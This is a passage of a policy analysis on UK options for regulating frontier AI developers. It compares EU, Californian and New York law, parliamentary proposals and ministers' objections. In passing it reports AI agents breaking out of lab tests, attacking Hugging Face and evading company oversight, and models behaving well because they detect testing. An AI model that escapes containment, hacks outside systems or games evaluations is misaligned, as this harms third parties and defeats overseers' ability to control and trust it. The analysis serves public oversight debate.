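In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. This law postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as some systems for recruitment or credit scoring, until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. It also banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission's online text of the Act marks the Omnibus's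 changes and shows none in Articles 91 to 93, so the Commission's powers over frontier developers did not change.

### Does the Act cover a model still in the laboratory?

The investigations may depend on an exemption for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. In October, lawyers questioned whether the Act covered the break-ins, because they happened during tests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026; Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

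The Commission could reasonably argue that once a company puts a model on the EU market, it must be able to show that it managed the risks of developing it. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. That wording would have little effect if a company never had to answer for anything that happened before release. On this reading, the Commission could ask about the three-day rule for every model that the developer later sold in Europe.

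It would have a weaker case over a model that the developer kept for itself. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, says the duties should not apply to a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that running experiments is such a process. But if the model also writes the code for the company's chatbot, the developer may struggle to argue that this work is not essential.

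EU courts have not yet ruled on these questions, so it is unclear whether the EU's law, the strongest of the three, covers the fourth day of internal use.

### California: write a policy and keep to it

California's law covers internal use more directly but requires less of the policy. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year.

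These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It must also cover security, the use of outside evaluators, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will evade the company's oversight. If the company makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. Anthropic's promise to publish by the day a change takes effect is stricter.

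Some information goes only to the state. According to *California Enacts SB 53*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, a company must send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do so every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The company must also report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

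*California SB 53* (2025) states that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but it does not make this a standard for judging their frameworks. If the developer in the example wrote the three-day rule into its framework, it would break the law by cutting the three days to two, but not by choosing three days, even if experts thought that reckless. It could also write that it tests models "for an appropriate period" before internal use, and keep the number of days private.

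In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Under SB 53 the state can only decide whether OpenAI followed its framework as written. A regulator with power over the policy could have told OpenAI to clarify the wording, whichever side was right.

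Companies can also separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its better-known *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. This is an understandable way to avoid being sued for missing a voluntary goal, but the policy people usually discuss may therefore not be the one that binds the company.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could apply to a company that published one rule and used another. But Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on older laws because SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

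### SB 53 after a year

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a long study of SB 53 on 10 November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as an attempt to gather evidence before deciding on firmer rules. Because companies know most about the technology, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims.

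The study supports that approach and credits it with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. But it finds that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a way to deal with AI that automates AI research. It also leaves basic questions open, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. These are large gaps for a law that had been in force for ten months. Hostility towards the industry or the state is unlikely to explain the criticism, because one of the writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

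SB 53's weakest part is how it checks compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Events since mostly support the objection. California learned how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents only by investigating the company after the attack on Hugging Face.

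On 18 November, California's government recommended going further by having the state set minimum standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and use, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes a power to limit AI systems that design their own successors. Newsom had already signed two related laws, one setting up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI and another creating a register of AI auditors. The recommendations are not yet law. If the legislature adopted them, California could judge the three-day rule against a public standard, and the developer's headquarters would be within the state's jurisdiction.

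### New York's variation

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have given the state a standard for overruling a company's judgement about whether to release a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments dropped the ban.

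*New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the final text requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and sets a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeated violation.

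The more important difference is that New York's Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, and lets it make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* adds that the state's attorney general will also be able to enforce some of the duties. Bank supervisors are used to reading internal policies and objecting to them, so the office could become more demanding than California's Office of Emergency Services. But the Act does not clearly let the office reject a framework because its safeguards are too weak, and any rules the office makes will have to stay within what the Act allows.

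*Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another American think tank, describes an emerging consensus on making developers publish and implement safety frameworks. That is fair, but the consensus covers only the easier part of the problem, which is holding developers to their own policies. On 1 January 2027, authorities will be able to punish a developer under two of the three laws for breaking its three-day rule, but only the EU's law will give them a way to argue that three days is not enough.

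### What Britain gets without legislating

UK officials can read everything these laws make public, including Californian frameworks, the reports that accompany new models, and the reasons companies give for important changes. Before SB 53, a developer could rewrite its framework without explaining why. AISI can now compare the explanations with its own test results without the developer's permission.

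Britain may also benefit when a company changes how it works worldwide. For example, the closer monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the break-ins protects British firms as much as EU ones. If the Commission made such a measure binding, Britain would benefit too.

UK officials have no right to see the confidential material, which includes the unredacted frameworks and model reports held in Brussels, the companies' answers to the Commission, and the summaries of internal use held in California. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement to protect it. The UK does not appear to have one for this purpose, and AISI might not qualify because it is not a regulator. SB 53 lets Californian officials pass incident reports to the federal government and to other parts of the state, but does not mention foreign governments.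 The UK could ask the developers for copies, but it would depend on their agreement, as AISI did when it started.

Britain also has no say in enforcement. A British company can send a complaint to the AI Office, and an engineer in London who knew of the three-day rule could perhaps use the Office's new whistleblowing tool. But the Commission decides whether to act on these reports, and a UK minister would learn the result only when it became public.

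### Are British users protected at second hand?

The best argument for relying on foreign law is that a developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If the EU made the developer in the example test for ten days and check that the model could not break out, British users would benefit too. The company could hardly set a separate waiting period for the UK, because the wait would come before anyone outside the company had the model. The UK would get safer development without paying for inspectors or giving companies a reason to stay away.

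This is a good argument for rules on training, containment and internal use. But in these areas the EU's authority is most in doubt, because of the research exemption, and the American laws leave the content of the policy to the company.

The EU has clearer authority once a model is on the market, but companies can more easily confine the protection to Europe at that stage. A company can switch on an extra filter for users in France and leave it off in Britain. If the Commission recalled a dangerous model, the order would cover only the EU market, and the company could go on selling the model in the UK. It might withdraw the model everywhere to avoid having to justify keeping it on sale in Britain, but British users would be relying on the company's concern for its reputation. Companies already release models on different dates in the two markets, so it is practical for them to treat the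 markets differently.

Foreign authorities also have their own public to protect. When the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, it asked whether any organisations based in the EU had been affected, according to Stanciuc. The Commission might treat an attack that hit only a hospital in Leeds as evidence about the model, but it would have a weaker reason to act, because its power to require safety measures depends on a risk at EU level.

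The laws may change for reasons unrelated to Britain. New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases before the law took effect, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules two years after passing them. CSIS notes that the US federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. If Congress overrode the state laws, UK officials could lose a steady supply of published frameworks without being consulted.

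Google DeepMind has its headquarters and develops models in London, but the British government has to ask for an unredacted copy of the company's safety framework. The EU's AI Office is entitled to one because Google has signed the EU's Code.

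## Proposals for a UK regulator, and the government's objections

Two parliamentary committees and two research groups have called for a UK body with legal powers over AI developers. Labour promised a law on the most powerful models in 2024, and ministers had still not ruled one out in September 2026. On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea because he feared Britain could lose access to those models.

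### The promised law

In its February 2024 response to the consultation on its white paper, the Conservative government conceded that highly capable general-purpose models did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit. Existing rules mostly applied to the organisations that used AI, which might be badly placed to spot dangers that arose during development. Ministers expected every country to need legislation eventually, but wanted to understand the risks better first.

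Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Its list of planned bills did not include one on AI.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a bill would come within a year. It would turn the developers' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties and give AISI more independence from ministers. By June 2025 the plan had grown to include copyright, and the bill had been delayed until the next session of Parliament at the earliest. Adding copyright probably made the bill harder to pass, because it tied rules for a handful of laboratories to a dispute between AI companies and the creative industries.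 *AI report card update!* (2026), a survey by the law firm Lewis Silkin, concluded in January that "a year of promises has yielded little by way of binding AI legislation."

The break-ins of summer 2026 revived the question. On 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to ask the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough or was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also wrote. Narayan (2026) told Byrne on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration."

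That answer committed ministers to nothing, perhaps because they had not agreed among themselves. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported on 8 October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Responsibility is also divided, since Narayan works in both the Cabinet Office and Reynolds's department. The government added the clause on AI agents to its cyber security bill in October, but it had not published a bill on frontier developers when Reynolds spoke.

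### What the MPs' committee found missing

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. The report lists ten gaps, starting with the lack of a definition of acceptable harms and risks. Public bodies have no statutory right of access to models, and nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims. Controls on training, containment and internal use are too weak, and developers can release a model without proving that it is safe. Developers have no general duty to report incidents, and the authorities lack powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Safeguards are also too weak for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. The last two gaps concern compensation for people who suffer harm and protection for whistleblowers.

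The committee warns that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee AISI access to new models before release. A statutory power would have to set the terms that AISI now negotiates each time, including which version the testers get, how early they get it and whether the company may log what they do. It would also have to mention documents, because a right to test the model in the three-day example would not include a right to read the rule under which the company put it to work on the fourth day.

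An independent verifier could test claims that outsiders now have to take on trust. For example, OpenAI says that its monitoring software would have raised an alarm more than a day before its agents got into Hugging Face. A verifier with legal powers could check this by running the software on the old transcripts. The committee also thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the work of checking AI systems and their makers' claims. Developers would presumably pay for much of this work, so a regulator would need some control over whom they hired, as financial regulators have over skilled persons.

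The three-day rule falls into the fourth gap, on training, containment and internal use. The committee wants "enforceable containment". Enforceability matters because OpenAI and Anthropic both had arrangements for isolating their tests, but no UK body could have made either company improve them. The committee also describes the internal use that concerns it as "pre-release". A law in those terms would cover a model on its fourth day in the laboratory if the company meant to release it later, but not a model that the company kept for its own research, which might be more dangerous.

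The seventh gap is the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment. The power to restrict could be more useful, because a regulator that could only halt a popular model would hesitate to act on incomplete evidence. With a power to restrict, it could let the model answer questions but not run as an agent, or limit it to vetted customers until the tests were finished. Anthropic already offers Mythos only to selected organisations, so limiting access is practical. An order of either kind would be easiest to enforce for customers in the UK. It would not stop engineers in California from using the model, though it might stop those at Google DeepMind's laboratory in London.

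The committee doubts that any single law would be enough. It suggests combining five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

A duty to prevent harm could lead courts to judge whether AI companies' internal policies are good enough, as the Bribery Act 2010 already does for policies against bribery. Under that Act, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The offence also covers foreign companies that do part of their business in the UK. Airbus, which is registered in the Netherlands and run from France, agreed in 2020 to pay the British authorities €991 million to settle a case under the Act.

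A similar law for AI could make a Californian developer defend its three-day rule before an English judge, but only after a model had caused harm. It would not help officials find bad rules that had not yet failed.

### Three other designs

In September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. It based its case on harm that AI already does to people, such as flagging workers for disciplinary action without good cause. The Bill would ban the most dangerous uses of AI, regulate others according to their risk, and impose strong sanctions on organisations that damaged people's rights.

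This regulator would cover more companies than any other in the debate. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reported that its remit would cover the entire AI supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the employer or police force that uses it. The committee thinks developers are too free to pass their liability on to these users, who are often less powerful and less able to identify the risks. It therefore wants due diligence duties for both developers and the organisations that use their systems, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The government's reply was due by mid-November.

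Due diligence generally means looking for risks, acting on them and keeping evidence of both. A developer with such a duty might have to show how it chose three days. But the committee is mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. A model that wrongly rejects job applicants falls much more clearly within a human rights regulator's remit than one that steals passwords from a software company.

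The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how data and AI affect society, proposed a regulator in July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, the regulator could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identified harm. That would give it a version of three of the four powers over a model being prepared for release. Whether it could act on the three-day rule would depend on the release conditions. If they covered only the finished model, a developer could meet them after months of reckless internal use.

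Researchers at GovAI suggested a narrower regulator in 2025, which would oversee the development of the most advanced AI. The three-day rule would fall within its remit, but a recruiter's use of a chatbot would not. They wanted the regulator to be flexible and to work from principles. Instead of setting a number of days, a principle might require a company to have good grounds to believe it can contain a new model before using it. The regulator would judge whether three days of a particular set of tests gave the company those grounds.

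Principles work better when technology changes, because the same wording can apply to next year's model. They are also harder for the regulator to apply, because an official who rejects a developer's grounds as inadequate has to understand the evidence nearly as well as the developer does, and may have to defend the decision on appeal.

The MPs want government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide how much risk society should accept. A regulator could then apply that decision to particular companies, without a minister choosing which one to stop. If Parliament also let the regulator set the level of risk, the regulator would be making a political judgement with little democratic authority, and companies would have good reason to challenge its decisions.

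### Would a law cost Britain access to the best models?

Reynolds gave the government's answer on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*. In *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, Constantin (2026) reports him saying that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that Britain would face a challenge if it took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models". Reynolds also argued that the AI race was largely between the United States and China. In *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Corbett (2026) adds that he thought it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

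Reynolds opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty, which he called "counter-productive", according to *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (Mercer, 2026). Days earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had said that such testing should become the norm. The two positions are compatible, since Reynolds could want every developer to agree to tests without wanting to compel any of them. They show that the dispute within government is more about whether to require testing than about whether it is worthwhile.

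The fear of losing access is realistic, because American companies have withdrawn products over British law before. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for online backups to new users in the UK, after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. But Apple kept selling phones and storage in the UK. An AI developer that disliked a UK law might similarly withhold one model or feature while keeping the rest of its business in the country.

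Some companies withdraw from a country and later return. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information and control and adding an age check. These changes met most of the authority's demands. A developer might hold out for longer against a demand to rewrite a rule on internal testing, because that would be more intrusive.

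The best figures on delays come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the GovAI study that is the source of the claim that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared when, or whether, each became available in the United States, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

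The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases. This total seems to count a model twice if it was late in both markets, since 11% of 375 (about 41) plus 7% (about 26) comes close to 68. They tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of the 68, mainly data protection law, especially its effect on training with personal data. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a lack of support for local languages. Models that handled images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than those that handled only text.

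Meta was the most cautious of the four companies, delaying or withholding about 15% of its releases in the UK and 26% in the EU. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a particular developer would respond to a new law. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one score. The EU had to wait once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. Delays also became less common over time.

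These results support part of what Reynolds said. Regulation does sometimes delay models, and one of the researchers, John Lidiard, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider this when designing AI rules. But it is uncertain whether regulation caused all the delays attributed to it, because a company that was not ready to launch has an incentive to blame regulators in public, and researchers working from public sources would often find it hard to tell.

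The study is much weaker evidence about a law that Britain has not passed. Data protection law restricts what developers may train on, which is expensive to change once a model exists, whereas a duty to hand over a testing policy would not require retraining. The UK and the EU also have very similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. The researchers think this is probably because EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If they are right, a new UK regulator could avoid some delays by publishing clear guidance early.

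The EU's AI Act would be a better comparison, but the data end too soon. The researchers found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any release, but the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reports their warning that enforcement could create barriers later. Repeating the study in a year or two would give far better evidence of how a law on frontier developers affects access.

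Britain has lost access to some models for a different reason. The GovAI study found that, in the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached the UK late. But it also notes that American export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable, which had been widely available, and the restricted version of Mythos. The study suggested that the US government's security concerns might now be a greater barrier than regulation. In September the White House had new models kept from AISI, which fits that suggestion. The UK had no AI law that could have provoked either decision.

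Reynolds could fairly reply that Britain should not give Washington another reason to impose tariffs. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules affected American technology companies. The risk of retaliation probably depends on which powers the law grants. Ordering an American model off the British market would be a much bigger provocation than requesting documents about it.

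Not regulating has drawbacks too. The Business and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could make the UK economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but argues that Britain will get the full benefit only if people trust the technology. In July the business minister Blair McDougall told the committee's inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), that companies' use of AI was often "quite widespread but quite shallow", partly because people were unsure how far to go with it. Nobody has shown that a regulator would change this, but early access to a model is worth less if businesses are afraid to use it.

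### Keeping AISI's doors open

Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, and ministers would not want to lose such warnings.

The MPs share the concern, and say that AISI's voluntary co-operation with developers and its ability to attract talented people must be protected. An obvious answer is to create a separate regulator and leave AISI as it is, which would avoid the problem with the amendment that would have given AISI enforcement powers.

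Aviation already separates investigation from licensing. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash but does not assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and can ground them. A pilot can be franker with an investigator who has no power to take away their licence, and the Branch can still publish its findings and recommend changes.

For AI, the difficulty would be deciding what AISI could tell the regulator. Developers would treat AISI as part of the regulator if it passed on everything. But if it passed on nothing, an AISI scientist who came across the three-day rule would have to keep quiet about it, and the regulator would need a second team of specialists from the same small pool. AISI could compromise by reporting only dangers above a level of seriousness that developers knew in advance. Developers would then lose confidentiality only in cases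 where it would be hard to defend.

AISI could still lose access to models even if the two bodies were separate. If the White House again asked American companies to keep their models from AISI, neither body's independence would help. A developer that resented the regulator could also stop co-operating with AISI in protest, since co-operation would still be voluntary. Parliament could prevent this by giving AISI a legal right to test models while keeping the deeper work on safeguards voluntary.

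Specialists also move between the state and the companies. In her letter, Onwurah asked how Matt Clifford, who represented the Prime Minister in preparations for the Bletchley summit, could take a global lobbying role at Anthropic and remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She called this "a clear conflict of interest." A body that could order Anthropic to change its policies would need stricter rules on such appointments, which might make it harder to recruit people who understand the models.

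### A regulator with no one to regulate?

Reynolds said that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Britain has no independent frontier developer and is not trying to create one. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee in July that the government was not spending large amounts of public money on a frontier language model, and was concentrating on other areas of AI where Britain was strong, such as computer vision and drug discovery.

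At the same hearing, Byrne asked how the UK could depend less on the United States, which had recently delayed British access to some advanced models. Narayan described a plan to gain leverage in stages. The government would first secure enough chips, then buy from more suppliers, and in a few areas, including some types of chip, have British companies make the products. Narayan expected this to give Britain much more leverage over the next five years. The plan is sensible industrial policy, but it would not help an official who discovered the three-day rule this winter.

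Reynolds's remark also overlooks Google DeepMind. Its parent company is American, but its headquarters are in London and it develops frontier models there. A UK regulator could visit its offices, interview the people who make decisions and enforce an order in a British court. A stronger objection is that a law enforceable only against companies based in Britain would put DeepMind at a disadvantage to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google might respond by moving sensitive work to California, leaving the UK with less influence than before.

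The government's own plans could make it easier for a regulator to inspect AI companies. Reynolds supports building more data centres in Britain so that more domestic data stays in the country, according to Mercer. If American developers ran or tested their models there, British inspectors could get access to the machines even when the managers were abroad. But developers could choose to put only routine work in those data centres.

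### Judging policies before the standards are settled

There is no consensus yet on what a good internal policy looks like. Rough describes AI safety as an emerging concept, with continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A regulator that fixed its standards now might make companies spend money on the wrong tests. It could also give official approval to a poor policy, which might be worse than no review.

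British regulators have previously judged companies' safety plans without a complete set of technical rules. In 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. After a public inquiry into the disaster, Parliament required the operator of each offshore installation to write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that it had identified the major dangers and had them under control. The operator could not run the installation until the regulator accepted the safety case.

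Something similar could fill the MPs' fifth gap, the lack of proof of safety before release. The developer would have to argue that three days of testing was enough, and the regulator could reject a weak argument without specifying how many days would be enough. Companies' safety frameworks and risk reports already contain much of the material for such an argument.

The evidence is less reassuring for AI than for gas. Engineers knew how gas burns and could calculate whether a wall would withstand a blast. An AI tester may not know whether a model behaved well because it was safe or because it could tell it was being tested, as AISI and Anthropic found with newer Claude models. A regulator could still reject a safety case that ignored this problem, but it could not be nearly as confident in those it accepted.

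Immature standards are a good reason to delay detailed regulation, but not access to companies' policies. Regulators will find it hard to develop good standards without seeing what companies do, how their internal rules differ and which ones fail.

### Conditions on selling AI in Britain

According to Constantin, Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Those terms would apply to any American company that wanted British customers, wherever it had built its laboratory, and would treat DeepMind and its American rivals alike.

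Medicines regulation is an example of how such a condition can affect a foreign company's internal practices. A manufacturer that wants to sell a drug in Britain must satisfy the medicines regulator about how it makes the drug as well as what the drug does, and British inspectors visit some factories abroad. They have no power to force their way into a factory in India, but the manufacturer lets them in because it wants the British licence.

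Parliament could make similar demands of any company selling a sufficiently capable model. The company would have to give a regulator its safety framework, its rules on internal use and the related test records. The regulator would assess them and could require improvements as a condition of staying on the market. For each model on sale, the regulator could ask how long the company tested it before engineers started using it, and what happened from the fourth day onwards.

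A developer could avoid some of this by never selling its most dangerous model. The regulator might then have to set conditions for the whole company, barring it from selling any model in Britain while it used another recklessly in its laboratory. This would give the regulator much more authority over a foreign company's affairs, and would be the power most likely to draw objections from the US government.

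Conditions on access to the UK market work poorly for open-weight models. The MPs' committee points out that Chinese developers increasingly release these models, and that they are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. A developer that gives a model away may have no British sales to lose. The regulator could set conditions for companies in the UK that host such a model or build it into their products, but it could not stop people from downloading copies or make the developer change its testing rules.

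A regulator's final sanction would be to take a model off the British market, which would cause the loss of access that Reynolds wants to avoid. The regulator would probably be as reluctant to do this as financial regulators would be to ban a critical supplier, so it would need lesser penalties, such as fines based on worldwide turnover or a ban on selling the company's next model. Such a ban might work well because it would threaten the company's future income without taking away the model people already used.

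Reynolds's argument is strongest against a law that made every new model wait for official approval. Developers release models every few weeks, Britain is a much smaller market than the United States or the EU, and a slow regulator could easily leave British users waiting for models already available elsewhere. The argument is much weaker against a duty to supply documents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already send their unredacted safety frameworks to the AI Office in Brussels, and sending copies to a UK regulator would take little extra work. They would have commercial and security concerns about who read the documents, but those would hardly justify withdrawing from a country of nearly 70 million people.

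A power to require changes is riskier, because a British order could conflict with what American or EU authorities wanted. Parliament could add that power later, once the regulator had read enough policies to know which changes to ask for. Until then, the regulator could question the three-day rule and publish its criticism, but the company could keep the rule.
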